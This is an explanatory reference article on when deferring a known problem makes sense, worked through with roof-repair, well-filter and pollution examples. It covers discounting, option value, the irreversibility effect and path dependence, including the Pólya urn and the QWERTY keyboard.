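# When to defer a foreseen problem, and when path dependence forbids it

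## What it means to defer a foreseen problem

To defer a problem is to put off the remedy, knowing about the problem and meaning to decide on the remedy later. Householders defer roof repairs, and governments defer bridge repairs, pension reform and rules for young industries. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) defer safety measures against harms that have not happened yet. Delay is often sensible, because people who wait tend to have more knowledge, better tools and more money. But sometimes the cheap remedy is no longer available by the time anyone returns to the problem.

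In heavy rain, a house's roof leaks a few drops into the attic, where a bucket catches them. A roofer quotes 10,000 for a proper repair. The owner defers the problem by checking that the beams are dry, deciding to leave the roof alone this year, and making a note to look again next autumn.

The same bucket could stand under the same leak for reasons other than deferral. A previous owner may have left it there, and the present one may be ignorant of the leak because they never go into the attic. An owner who knows about the leak but has no intention of fixing it, and no date for doing so, is neglecting it. An owner who plans to demolish the house in three years may refuse ever to repair the roof, and could well be right. A visitor to the attic could not tell these cases apart, because they differ in what the owner knows and intends. For the same reason, an owner can easily claim to be deferring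 the repair, and other people will struggle to check whether that is true.

Postponing a project is arguably a decision in its own right. In *Postponement as a capital budgeting decision*, Work (1963) distinguished it from accepting or rejecting the project, and hypothesized that a firm free to postpone would sometimes meet its financial aims better than one following the usual theory. The US Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, in its *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42* (2012), counts maintenance as "deferred" if an agency did not do it when it should have or when it had planned to, so a pipe replacement that an engineer moved to next year for good reasons goes into the same total as one that everybody forgot.

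US civilian agencies reported $80 billion of deferred maintenance for 2022, up 57% in five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Maintenance and Repair at Civilian Agencies* (2024). The military's figure is $285 billion, according to *Installation Maintenance* (August 2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Department of Defense aims to fund 90% of its maintenance needs, but the armed services fund about 80%. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since the money is also needed elsewhere. But GAO also found that the department had not fully assessed the risks of the shortfall, and described some barracks as "chronically neglected". An organisation that postpones work without finding out the risks is not really deciding to defer it, even if its accounts list the work as deferred.

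### The argument for waiting, premise by premise

Spelled out, the roof owner's case for leaving the bucket in place has four premises:

1. The remedy will still be there later, at a bearable cost.
2. The wait gains something.
3. The harm in the meantime is small or repairable.
4. Someone will in fact act in time.

This reference uses these four conditions to organise its discussion, and economists have no standard test of that name. The argument requires all four to hold at once, so meeting one very well does not make up for failing another.

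Suppose the first fails. Damp gets into the beams, and after two winters the roofer has to rebuild the roof instead of patching it. The owner can no longer get the 10,000 repair, whatever they learned or earned in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service reports that when a neglected roof or pipe gives way, the emergency repair may cost three to ten times more than preventive maintenance would have.

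If the second fails, the owner will face the same choice next year with the same information and the same money, and the attic will be wetter. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post about when to hold off from risky actions, MichaelA (2023) argues more generally that delay can beat acting now only if the decision will be better informed later or the action will do more good later. Delaying work on the roof brings a modest gain of the second kind, because the owner can use the money in the meantime.

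The third condition concerns harm that a later remedy cannot undo. The foundation of one US Indian Health Service hospital was sinking, and a gap opened between the emergency department's entrance and the ground outside. A patient fell at the gap and was injured. The agency can still fix the foundation, perhaps even at the old price, but that will not undo the patient's injury.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because it concerns the owner rather than the roof. Each autumn the owner may look at the leak, find the first three conditions satisfied, and put off the repair for another year. The ceiling can still come down even if each of those decisions is defensible. Some people guard against this by choosing in advance an event that will trigger action, but that only helps if they then act.

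All four conditions are matters of degree. The first, as MichaelA points out, depends on how much of the benefit a similar action could still achieve later, and with how little extra harm. A remedy that would be half as effective later only half meets this condition.

### Discounting, sunk cost and irreversibility

Three ideas from economics make the conditions more exact. *Discounting* means counting a future cost or benefit for less than a present one. An owner who can earn 5% a year on savings, and who must pay a roofer 10,000 in ten years' time, needs to set aside only about 6,139 today. That smaller sum is the present value of the bill. In general, an amount X due in t years has the present value

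X / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate, here 5%.

For a household, r is roughly what its money could earn elsewhere. Choosing a rate is harder for governments, and many economists think they should start from people's welfare instead of market returns. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) sets out the three parts of the 3.5% rate that the UK Treasury used until this year: 0.5% for plain preference for the present, 2% because people will probably be richer later and need an extra pound less, and 1% for the chance of a catastrophe. After the review, the government cut the headline rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) announced in November, and the Treasury revised its appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2026), to match.

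Freeman and Groom also recommended a much lower rate, 1.5%, for measures such as pandemic preparation that protect society against severe shocks. They reasoned that these measures help most when society is at its poorest, and that a benefit is worth more to people who have little. A lower rate reduces what a government gains by postponing the expense.

A *sunk cost* is money or effort that nobody can recover. If the owner paid 2,000 last year for a patch that failed, that money is gone whether or not the roofer comes back, so it should not affect this year's decision. What the patch left behind can matter if it makes the proper repair cheaper or more expensive. People find it hard to ignore sunk costs, and will continue with a bad plan because they have already paid for half of it. Sunk cost also gives an owner some reason to hesitate before starting the repair, because the 10,000 can go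 to something else only until the roofer starts work.

*Irreversible* means impossible to undo, or possible to undo only with far more money or effort than avoiding it would have taken. The owner can paint over a stained ceiling cheaply and replace a rotten beam at much greater expense, but cannot replace a painted ceiling from the seventeenth century. MichaelA distinguishes effects that fade when people stop sustaining them from effects that somebody must actively reverse, and expects fading to matter more in most cases. That seems plausible for the cases in the post, such as politicians' attention to an issue, but leaks do not fade.

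Irreversibility can be a reason to wait or a reason to act quickly, so an argument about deferring a problem should consider whether the remedy is irreversible and whether the harm is. An irreversible remedy favors waiting, especially when the future is uncertain and keeping the choice open has value in itself (option value). Acting quickly is favored if the harm is irreversible, or if delay leads to lock-in, a state that has become much harder to leave than it was to avoid.

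### When another year's delay pays

With the future known, the owner can work out the right date exactly. Call the price of the repair C and the harm the leak does in a year h. Repairing today costs C. Repairing in a year costs the year's harm plus next year's price, C′, and both fall a year from now, so their present value is (h + C′) / (1 + r). Waiting is cheaper if that is less than C. Multiply both sides by 1 + r, take C from each, and the condition becomes

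rC > h + (C′ − C)

The left side is what the owner gains by keeping the money for another year. The right side is what the owner loses by waiting, which is the year's harm plus the rise in the price. *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011) gives the same rule for roads, water systems and power stations, but replaces the harm with the benefit lost by not yet having the project. An agency can end up paying for unused capacity if it builds a road too early, or leave drivers in a queue if it builds too late.

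Now put in numbers. With C at 10,000 and r at 5%, a year's delay saves 500. Let the leak do 300 of harm in the first year and 100 more in each year after that. The first year's delay gains 500 and costs 300, so the owner should wait. The second gains 500 and costs 400, so the owner should wait again. In the third year the harm reaches 500, the gain has gone, and the owner should call the roofer. The present value of everything the owner pays, harm included, shows how much is at stake:

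| Date of repair | Total cost in present value |
|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 |
| After 1 year | 9,810 |
| After 2 years | 9,719 |
| After 3 years | 9,719 |
| After 4 years | 9,801 |
| After 10 years | 11,621 |

Repairing the roof at the best time saves the owner 281, less than 3% of the bill. Delaying the repair for ten years costs 1,621 more than doing it immediately. For this roof, then, an owner who doubts that anyone will actually call the roofer in two years does better to call now. The rule covers the first three conditions (the price, the gain, the harm) and assumes the fourth is met.

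The date is sensitive to the inputs. If the price of the repair also rises by 300 a year, the first year's delay costs 600 and saves only 500, so the owner should repair at once. If better materials lower the price by 300 a year, the owner should wait five years. At the UK's old discount rate of 3.5%, a year's delay saves 350 and the roof can wait one year. At the new rate of 3%, it saves 300, which equals the first year's harm, so waiting gains nothing. Even a small risk of collapse can remove the reason to wait. If an emergency repair costs three times the normal price, a 1% chance of needing one during the first year adds 200 to the expected cost of waiting, which cancels the original first-year margin.

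The sums treat the repair as permanent, but asphalt shingles last 18 to 25 years. If each repair will eventually need replacing, a year's delay also postpones the replacement, which favours waiting somewhat longer. The year-by-year test also works only while harm and price change steadily, because a year in which waiting does little harm may come just before one in which it does great harm. Otherwise, Jenkins and colleagues advise calculating the project's value for every possible starting date, discounting all the values to the same day, and choosing the date with the highest value.

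If the harm stays at 300 a year and the price at 10,000, waiting gains the owner 200 every year, so the owner should never repair. The harm, continued for ever, has a present value of 6,000, which is less than the roofer's bill. If the harm stays at 600 a year instead, the owner should repair today. With constant numbers, the owner should repair either now or never, so anyone who proposes to defer a problem rather than live with it needs to explain what will change, whether that is the harm, the price, the money available or what is known.

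Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reach a similar result for a single loss that grows until someone takes it. Postponing the loss is worthwhile while it grows more slowly than the discount rate, and if both rates are constant, anyone who waits at first will wait for ever. Suppose a debt of 10,000 grows at 3% a year and the debtor discounts at 5%. After fifty years the debtor owes about 43,800, but the present value of that sum is only about 3,800, so by this calculation the debtor should still wait. Tannira and Bettencourt call this course "ruinous" and compare it to runaway personal and national debt. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores whether anybody will be able to pay 43,800, which is the first condition again.

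With AI, people dispute nearly every input to this decision. Those who would put off a given safety measure mostly expect it to become easier as researchers understand the systems better and perhaps get help from the systems themselves. Those who would act now expect the harm to arrive suddenly rather than gradually, and expect the measure to become harder to add as companies and customers come to rely on systems built without it. Much of the debate therefore consists of sequencing arguments, which are claims that one thing must, or need not, come before another. Both camps could accept the roof owner's rule and still disagree about when to act, because nobody has a firm estimate of how much work the measure would take or measurements of how fast the problem is growing.

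## Waiting in order to learn, and what it can cost

Unlike the owner of the leaking roof, people who put off larger problems seldom know how much harm the problem will do each year, and many wait because they expect to find out. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by the French economist Claude Henry put this reason for waiting into mathematical form.

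*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The owner can predict the value of the crops fairly well, but not the value of the forest, where a plant might yield a valuable medicine. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the farm's value with the forest's average value and favours the larger. But clearing the forest is irreversible, whereas an owner who waits a year can let botanists study it and then decide whether to clear it. So clearing now makes sense only if the farm's value exceeds the forest's average value by some margin.

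The argument depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice and some prospect of learning, but not on the owner being risk-averse. An owner who cares only about the average result should still keep the forest if the farm's margin is too small.

### Putting a price on the wait

Suppose a town suspects that a solvent is seeping into its well. A filter costs 100, and nobody would buy it second-hand. There is an even chance that the solvent is harmless, in which case the filter is worth nothing, and an even chance that it is dangerous, in which case the filter is worth 240. A laboratory will know which in a year. If the solvent is dangerous, a year without the filter loses 40 of the 240. (Leave discounting aside.)

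Buying the filter now is worth half of 240, minus 100, or 20 on average. If the town waits, half the time it learns that it needs no filter and spends nothing, and half the time it pays 100 for a benefit of 200. Waiting is therefore worth 50 on average, so the town should wait. But if a year's delay reduced the benefit by 110 instead of 40, the late filter would gain only 30 when the solvent is dangerous. Waiting would then be worth 15 on average, and the town should buy now.

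Write p for the chance that the problem is real, C for the cost of the remedy and L for what the delay loses if the problem is real. As long as the remedy would still be worth buying after bad news, the advantage of waiting over acting now is

(1 − p)C − pL

The value of waiting is the expected saving from not buying a needless filter, minus the expected loss from delay. If the loss would be 40, waiting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to the town, and if it would be 110, waiting is worth 50 − 55 = −5. The 240 doesn't affect the choice, because the town gets it whether it buys now or later, less the loss from delay if it buys later. A graver danger is a reason to hurry only if it also makes the delay more harmful, though it often does.

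Economists have cut this sum up in several ways and given the pieces confusingly similar names. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sorted them out using two periods. The definitions compare the average value of four courses:

- *Now*: act today.
- *Never*: do not act today or later.
- *Later, blind*: hold off today, and decide next period with today's information.
- *Later, informed*: hold off today, and decide next period once the uncertainty has gone.

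From these come three quantities:

Net present value = Now − Never

Simple option value = Later, blind − Never

Quasi-option value = Later, informed − Later, blind

Quasi-option value is the part of the value of waiting that comes from learning. Simple option value is what the chance to act later would be worth if nobody learned anything. Traeger proves that one should act now only if the net present value of acting now exceeds the sum of these two values. The value of acting later without learning cancels out of that sum, so the rule amounts to checking whether acting now is worth more than waiting to learn.

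The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define option value differently, as the better of "Now" and "Later, informed" minus the better of "Now" and "Never". It measures what the chance to wait adds to a now-or-never choice. One should wait if it is above zero, and otherwise follow the ordinary rule of acting if the net present value is positive.

The town would gain nothing by deciding later without news, since the delayed filter would bring 100 on average and cost 100. All the value of waiting comes from the laboratory's news. In one of Traeger's examples, by contrast, a project costs 1 and is worth 0 or 4 with equal odds, so it is a good bet even for someone who never learns which. Delaying that project reduces its value only through discounting.

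| Case | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, delay loses 40 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 | Wait |
| Filter, delay loses 110 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0 | Act now |
| Traeger's project, 1 next period worth 0.9 today | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Traeger's project, 1 next period worth 0.6 today | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | Act now |

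The third row shows why the simple option value matters. An analyst who compared the net present value of 1 with the quasi-option value alone would start the project at once and lose 0.35, because that comparison treats postponing the project as losing it. For this project, waiting is better unless the discount rate is above 50% per period, which makes 1 next period worth less than two-thirds today. Only someone who is very impatient, or whose periods are very long, should start without waiting for the news.

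The OECD warns that environmental economists also use "option value" to mean the difference between the most that people would pay in advance for an uncertain benefit and the benefit they would get on average. That difference depends on people's dislike of risk and is not part of the argument about waiting.

### The option to invest

Dixit and Pindyck, writing about business, compared a chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the widgets are worth $1,100 today on average, so a firm that builds now can expect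 to gain $300. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, has an even chance of gaining $850 a year from now, and that chance is worth $386 today.

Investing "kills" the option, as Pindyck puts it, so the firm should count the option's value as a cost. The full cost of the factory is then $1,186 ($800 to build it plus $386 for the lost option), which is more than the $1,100 it would bring in. But the firm should build at once if the factory cost less than $642 or the chance of a price rise were above 88%. It may also have to move quickly if a patent is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

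In a longer version, which Pindyck takes from the economists McDonald and Siegel, the value of a finished project drifts up and down without end, so there is always more to learn. Suppose the discount rate is 4%, the value typically moves by 20% a year, and a finished project would pay its owner 4% of its value a year. Under Pindyck's formula, the firm waits until the project is worth twice what it costs. If the value typically moves by 30% a year instead, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. If the value moves by 20% but the finished project would pay 8% a year, the firm gives up more by waiting, and the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost. If the firm gives up nothing by waiting, it never invests, however valuable the project becomes.

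Those thresholds are high, and they apply to a firm that bears the cost of its own delay in lost income. When a government or a company puts off a safety measure, other people may bear most of the losses. Someone could quote the thresholds to justify putting off nearly anything, but the case for waiting is sound only if somebody has counted those people's losses too.

Estimates from outside business are rare. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa and estimated the cost of committing at once, rather than taking another year to learn about the benefits, at over 75%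 of what people would pay for the improvement. That estimate is based on only 158 respondents.

### When the harm is irreversible too

Many problems combine an irreversible remedy, which favours waiting, with irreversible harm, which favours acting quickly. Money spent on equipment to clean power station smoke is wasted if the smoke proves harmless, but if a government waits and the smoke proves harmful, lakes may already be acidic. Pindyck (2001) observes in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects. Ignoring the sunk cost biases the analysis towards adopting a policy, while ignoring the lasting damage biases it against adoption.

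Pindyck works through an example with invented numbers. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and the accumulated pollution decays at 2% a year, so half is gone after about 35 years. Society can end the emissions permanently by spending $2 billion, none of which it can recover. The discount rate is 4%.

A ton emitted today does $20 of harm in its first year and less each year after. Decay and discounting together reduce the yearly harm by 6% a year, so the present value of the ton's total harm is $20 / 0.06, or about $333. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of harm, and the same emissions every year forever do harm with a present value of $100 million / 0.04, or $2.5 billion. The policy costs $2 billion, so its net present value is $0.5 billion and it would pass an ordinary net-present-value test.

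Suppose that in ten years people will learn whether the harm from then on is $10 or $30 per ton per year, with equal odds. Ending the emissions is worthwhile at that point only if the harm is above $16, so a society that waits will adopt the policy if the harm is $30 and drop it if the harm is $10. Waiting replaces a payment of $2 billion today with an even chance of paying $2 billion in ten years. The expected cost of that later payment is $0.670 billion in present value, so waiting saves $1.330 billion.

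Waiting also does harm. Ten more years of emissions cost $0.824 billion, and if the news is good, society lets the emissions continue forever at $10 a ton, which adds an expected $0.419 billion. The total, $1.243 billion, is $0.087 billion less than the saving, so it is better to wait.

If the remedy and the uncertainty stay the same but the pollution decays at 1% a year instead, half of it is still there after 69 years, and each ton does $400 of harm instead of $333. Delay still saves $1.330 billion, but the harm it causes rises to $1.492 billion, so adopting the policy at once is now better by $0.162 billion.

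| Decay per year | Harm per ton after ten years | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Lost by waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.492 | Adopt now, by 0.162 |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, by 0.341 |
| 2%, with 90% of the cost recoverable | $10 or $30 | 0.726 | 0.824 | Adopt now, by 0.098 |

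In the third and fourth rows, Pindyck widens the range of possible harm while keeping the average at $20. The case for waiting becomes much stronger, even though the worst case is now worse, and waiting is the better choice even with the slower decay. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", because only the good outcome affects the decision. After bad news, society adopts the policy anyway, so acting early would have spared it only the ten years of emissions, and their average cost has not changed. After good news, a society that waited has saved its 2 billion, and the better the news, the less harm it suffers from having left the pollution alone.

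This result is correct for the example, but it doesn't justify relaxing about extreme risks in general. It depends on the policy costing the same 2 billion, and working just as well, after the worst news as after merely bad news. If the remedy came too late to help in the worst case, then making that case more likely or more severe would count against waiting. In the town's calculation, the same consideration enters through L.

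The last row of the table concerns a policy that society can partly undo. If the news is good, society ends the policy and recovers 90% of the cost. This makes acting early less risky, so adopting now is better even at the faster decay rate. With the wider range of harm, early adoption is better only if society can recover more than about 75% of the cost. A cautious government could therefore choose remedies it can withdraw, such as leased equipment, although Pindyck notes that firms may delay their own investments if they expect a policy to be reversed.

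Pindyck also considers partial cuts in emissions, where each further ton costs more to remove than the last. If removing the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by 0.068 billion, and society then cuts a lot or a little depending on what it has learned. If the first ton costs $1,000, cutting emissions by about 60% now is better by 0.076 billion. In both cases society gets only one chance to cut. A government that could make the cheap cuts now and decide on the expensive ones later would presumably do better than one limited to a single cut.

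Waiting can be the best choice even when the damage is permanent. In a more general model, Pindyck let society act at any time and assumed that the pollution never clears. When the harm from a given amount of pollution fluctuated by 20% a year, it was still best to wait until the policy's benefits were more than twice its cost.

### Does expecting to learn call for more caution?

Many people drew the broader lesson from the forest example that a society expecting to learn more about a danger should do less irreversible damage in the meantime. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) reports that a number of economists had used it to argue for cutting greenhouse gases faster. But Arrow, Fisher and Henry had proved it only for special cases, which *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann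 and Fisher, 2002) describes as all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount invested. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the effect can fail outside such cases.

De Lara (2018) helps explain why in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*. A person who expects news wants the same things as one who does not, but also wants to be able to use the news. If doing more today makes the news less useful, expecting news is a reason to do less today. Clearing the forest makes the botanists' work useless to the forest's owner, so the owner should hold back. In other problems, doing more today can make the news more useful. For example, a country that has already emitted a lot may have more to gain from learning how dangerous the gas is.

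Epstein's own counterexample concerns a saver who divides some wealth over three years. Money saved in the first year earns a fixed return. Money saved in the second earns an unknown return, about which the saver will learn something at the start of that year. Saving keeps options open, since nobody can invest money they have already spent. The prospect of news makes the saver save more in the first year if they are fairly relaxed about spending more in one year and less in another. A saver who wants steady spending saves less. The news will help them divide their money between the second and third years, so those years will go better than they would have without it, and the saver spends more now to even things out.

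Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar tension for a product that accumulates and may prove toxic, and derived an exact condition. Better information makes people better off on average later, so they worry less about the future and consume more of the product now. But it also means that their later exposure will swing with the news, and people who save against uncertainty will consume less now. The outcome depends on the utility function v, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Write A = −v″/v′ for their aversion to risk and P = −v‴/v″ for their *prudence*, the strength of their urge to save when the future becomes riskier. More learning means more caution now only if

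P > 2A

In the most common family of utility functions, γ is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when people become 1% richer. At consumption c, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and most of that range is above 1. In their simulations with γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative case cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people could not remove the product once it had accumulated. With γ at 1, learning made no difference until the inability to remove the product began to limit people's choices. With γ at 2, learning raised early consumption when people could reverse the accumulation, and could raise or lower it when they could not.

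Climate economists also had to consider that remedies can be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed this against irreversible damage. A society might emit less now to avoid lasting damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid paying for equipment that proves useless. Ulph and Ulph added learning to an existing model of global warming and found that, for most parameter values, a society that expects better information should cut emissions *less* now than one that does not.

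That result is no more general than the one it contradicts. *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy* (Bretteville and Aaheim, 2003) reviews several later findings that depend on details of the models. Kolstad had assumed that pollution equipment never wears out, and Brekke and Lystad found that even a little wear reversed the conclusion. Fisher and Narain pointed out that in another of Kolstad's models society never wanted to remove gas from the air, so being unable to do so had no effect. Learning also has to be fast to matter. If the pollution clears and the equipment wears out before people learn more, neither limits their choices when they want to change course.

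Narain and colleagues defend the irreversibility effect more directly. They argue that conditions like the one on prudence guarantee the effect, but that it can also occur without them. In their simulations, which separated dislike of risk from the wish for steady consumption (γ combines the two), only the wish for steady consumption made the effect fail. They regard such cases as special. That may be right for a company adding up its profits over the years, but it is less obvious for a society in which people need to eat every year. Gollier and Treich, in a later chapter, still judged that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty "has a weak economic basis". The expectation of knowing more later is therefore not a sufficient argument for either restraint now or carrying on.

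### If the news is late, unclear or ignored

All these models assume that news arrives on a fixed date, but in practice it may not come. The OECD chapter says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the example of the well, waiting is worth 50 if the laboratory produces a result and nothing if it does not, because the town would then be buying next year without the result. Buying now is worth 20, so the town should wait only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance of getting the result.

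The result also has to be reliable enough. If the laboratory's test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the solvent is dangerous, waiting is worth 40 instead of 50. At 70% it is worth 20, the same as buying now, and if the test is any less accurate the town should not wait. Research also doesn't always narrow the range of possibilities. Bretteville and Aaheim point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a wider range of future warming in 2001 than in 1995 because scientists understood the underlying processes better. Such research can still be worth waiting for if it would change what people do, but waiting for the experts to agree could take a very long time.

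Accurate information can arrive too late to be useful. If each year without the filter loses another 40 when the solvent is dangerous, a result in two years is worth waiting for because waiting is worth 30, but a result in three years is not because waiting is worth only 10. The OECD chapter makes the same point about global warming: if the warming is real, the damage grows while people study it, and the losses from waiting have to include that growth.

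Waiting also helps only if the town uses what it learns. A council that would buy the filter only half the time after a bad result gets only half the value from waiting, or 25. If there is also a 30% chance that the result never comes, the value falls to 17.5 and the town would do better to buy the filter today, although waiting would still be better with either doubt alone. The value of waiting for information therefore depends on the fourth condition, that someone will act in time, so an agency that has ignored its last three reports has little reason to wait for a fourth.

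### Learning by trial

The town's laboratory does its work whether or not the town buys a filter. Some knowledge comes this way, with time or from other people's research, but some comes only from trying something. Suppose no laboratory can identify the solvent, and the town can find out only by spending 15 on a small trial filter and checking what it catches over a year. Waiting without the trial is now worth nothing, buying the full filter today is worth 20, and running the trial before deciding is worth 35. The town should be willing to pay up to 30 for the trial, which is the Dixit–Pindyck value in the first row of the earlier table.

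With this kind of learning, "wait until we know more" can be the worst choice available. It is also tempting, because every town with a suspect well would prefer that another town pay for the trial. Anyone who defers a remedy in order to learn should be able to say who is doing the learning and how. This matters especially when the doubt is about the remedy, since people often cannot find out whether a measure works, or what it costs to run, without using it somewhere.

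Trials of a dangerous activity are different, because the trial itself may do the harm. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study people who profit from an activity whose effects accumulate. Once the total passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe becomes more likely. The lack of a catastrophe so far is some evidence that the tipping point is further off than it might have been, and the authors call the influence of this evidence on decisions a "pseudo-learning effect".

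Such good news is easy to overrate. Suppose there is an even chance that no tipping point exists, and that otherwise it is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps. The first step then carries a 5% risk of crossing it. After five safe steps, the chance that there is no tipping point has risen from 50% to 67%, but the risk of the next step has also risen, to 6.7%, because the remaining danger is spread over fewer steps. This example assumes that people notice at once when they cross the tipping point. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, crossing it only makes a catastrophe more likely, so people could already be past it without knowing it. Whether using AI reveals its dangers in time is also disputed, both in economic models of AI adoption and in option-value arguments about AI law.

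If the people in charge read such evidence too optimistically, someone else may need to restrain them. A companion paper, *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), considers decision-makers who can see how much has accumulated but hold biased beliefs about the risk. Rules can't cover every contingency, so society has to leave these decision-makers some discretion. Guillouet and Martimort find that a simple cap on early activity can make society better off, even though a perfectly informed and unbiased decision-maker would not need one.

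## Path dependence and lock-in

Clearing a forest is irreversible from the first day, but many other choices are easy to reverse at first and become harder to reverse as other people build on them. The first railway in a region can use any width of track, but later railways have to match those already built. Someone who puts off a remedy may find that it is still available but costs many times as much, so the first condition fails even though no single step was irreversible.

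In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if much earlier events, including chance ones, can significantly influence its outcome. Mathematicians have a simple model of such a process.

### The urn

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between none and all.

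If a fraction s of the n balls is red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability s, so the expected share afterwards is

(sn + s) / (n + 1) = s

The expected final share therefore always equals the present share, so it is easy to measure how much each draw matters. The first draw changes the urn from one red ball in two to two in three or one in three, which moves the expected final share by 1/6. Before the 99th draw, the urn holds 100 balls. If 50 of them are red, the draw changes the share to 51/101 or 50/101, a move of only 1/202.

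Changing the expected share of red also takes more balls as the urn fills. At the start, adding one red ball raises that share from 1/2 to 2/3. In the even urn with 100 balls, the same change takes 50 red balls.

The order of the draws doesn't matter, as Page (2005) points out in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*. Three reds followed by a blue have the same probability as a blue followed by three reds (1 in 20), and both leave the same urn. Early draws matter more only because later draws tend to copy them. The odds of future draws depend only on how many balls of each colour are in the urn. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and keeps "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter too. Jurors who vote in turn are in a phat-dependent process if they consider only the count of earlier votes, and in a path-dependent one if they also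 care who voted first. A state-dependent process, the third kind, has a fixed and finite number of possible situations, and the current one contains all the relevant information. If two parties take turns at the top of the ballot paper, for example, it is enough to know which of them was there last time.

Page also distinguishes between history affecting the next outcome and history affecting the long run. Suppose the person drawing from the urn adds a ball of the opposite colour after each draw. Each draw still affects the next, but the urn always ends up half red and half blue. In early Stuart England, men took turns holding parliamentary seats, so who held a seat one year depended on who had held it before, yet over time each eligible man served about equally often. A theorem shows that early history has no effect on a process's long-run pattern if the process has finitely many states,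 follows fixed rules and can eventually get from any state to any other. Anyone who thinks an early choice will have a permanent effect should be able to say which of those assumptions fails.

Many writers explain path dependence by *increasing returns*, which means that a choice becomes more rewarding the more often people make it. Page uses two more urns to show that neither implies the other. The first starts with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. Each draw makes its own colour less likely next time, which is the opposite of increasing returns. But if we count red and maroon as one colour, and green and brown as another, this is an ordinary Pólya urn, whose proportions can settle anywhere. In the second urn, drawing red or blue makes that colour more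 likely, but blue gains so much faster that it always takes over. Page thinks petrol cars beat steam and electric ones in this way and would have won however often one reran history, though nobody can check that. Still, a technology can improve with use without owing its success to an early lead.

According to Page, history matters mainly because one choice gets in the way of another. Suppose five people can buy either of two kinds of typewriter, and each sale makes that kind more useful to everybody. If owning one kind is no obstacle to buying the other, all five eventually own both, whichever sold first. The order of sales has a lasting effect only if buying one kind makes the other less worth having. Limits on money, land and time often have this effect.

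Page imagines an official who cannot undo an approved project but can always return to a rejected one. Suppose three projects each lose 5 on their own, but every pair adds 6 if the official approves both. The official can reject the first two, then approve all three when the third arrives, for a total gain of 3. The official can always make up for earlier rejections this way if projects only help each other, but if they can obstruct each other, an approval that makes sense this year may rule out something better next year.

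### How an early lead becomes permanent

David's example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and other inventors had found ways to avoid the jams altogether. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its first teachers used QWERTY. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

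David gives three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system have to fit each other, as a typist's skill is useful only on a matching keyboard. The second is economies of scale in common use. Employers preferred the machine most typists knew, and typists preferred to learn the machine most employers had. The third is investment that people cannot easily recover or convert. Makers adapted their keyboards to the typists because changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining a typist was not. The economic historian Puffert notes that long-lasting equipment alone produces a weaker path dependence, which ends when the equipment wears out.

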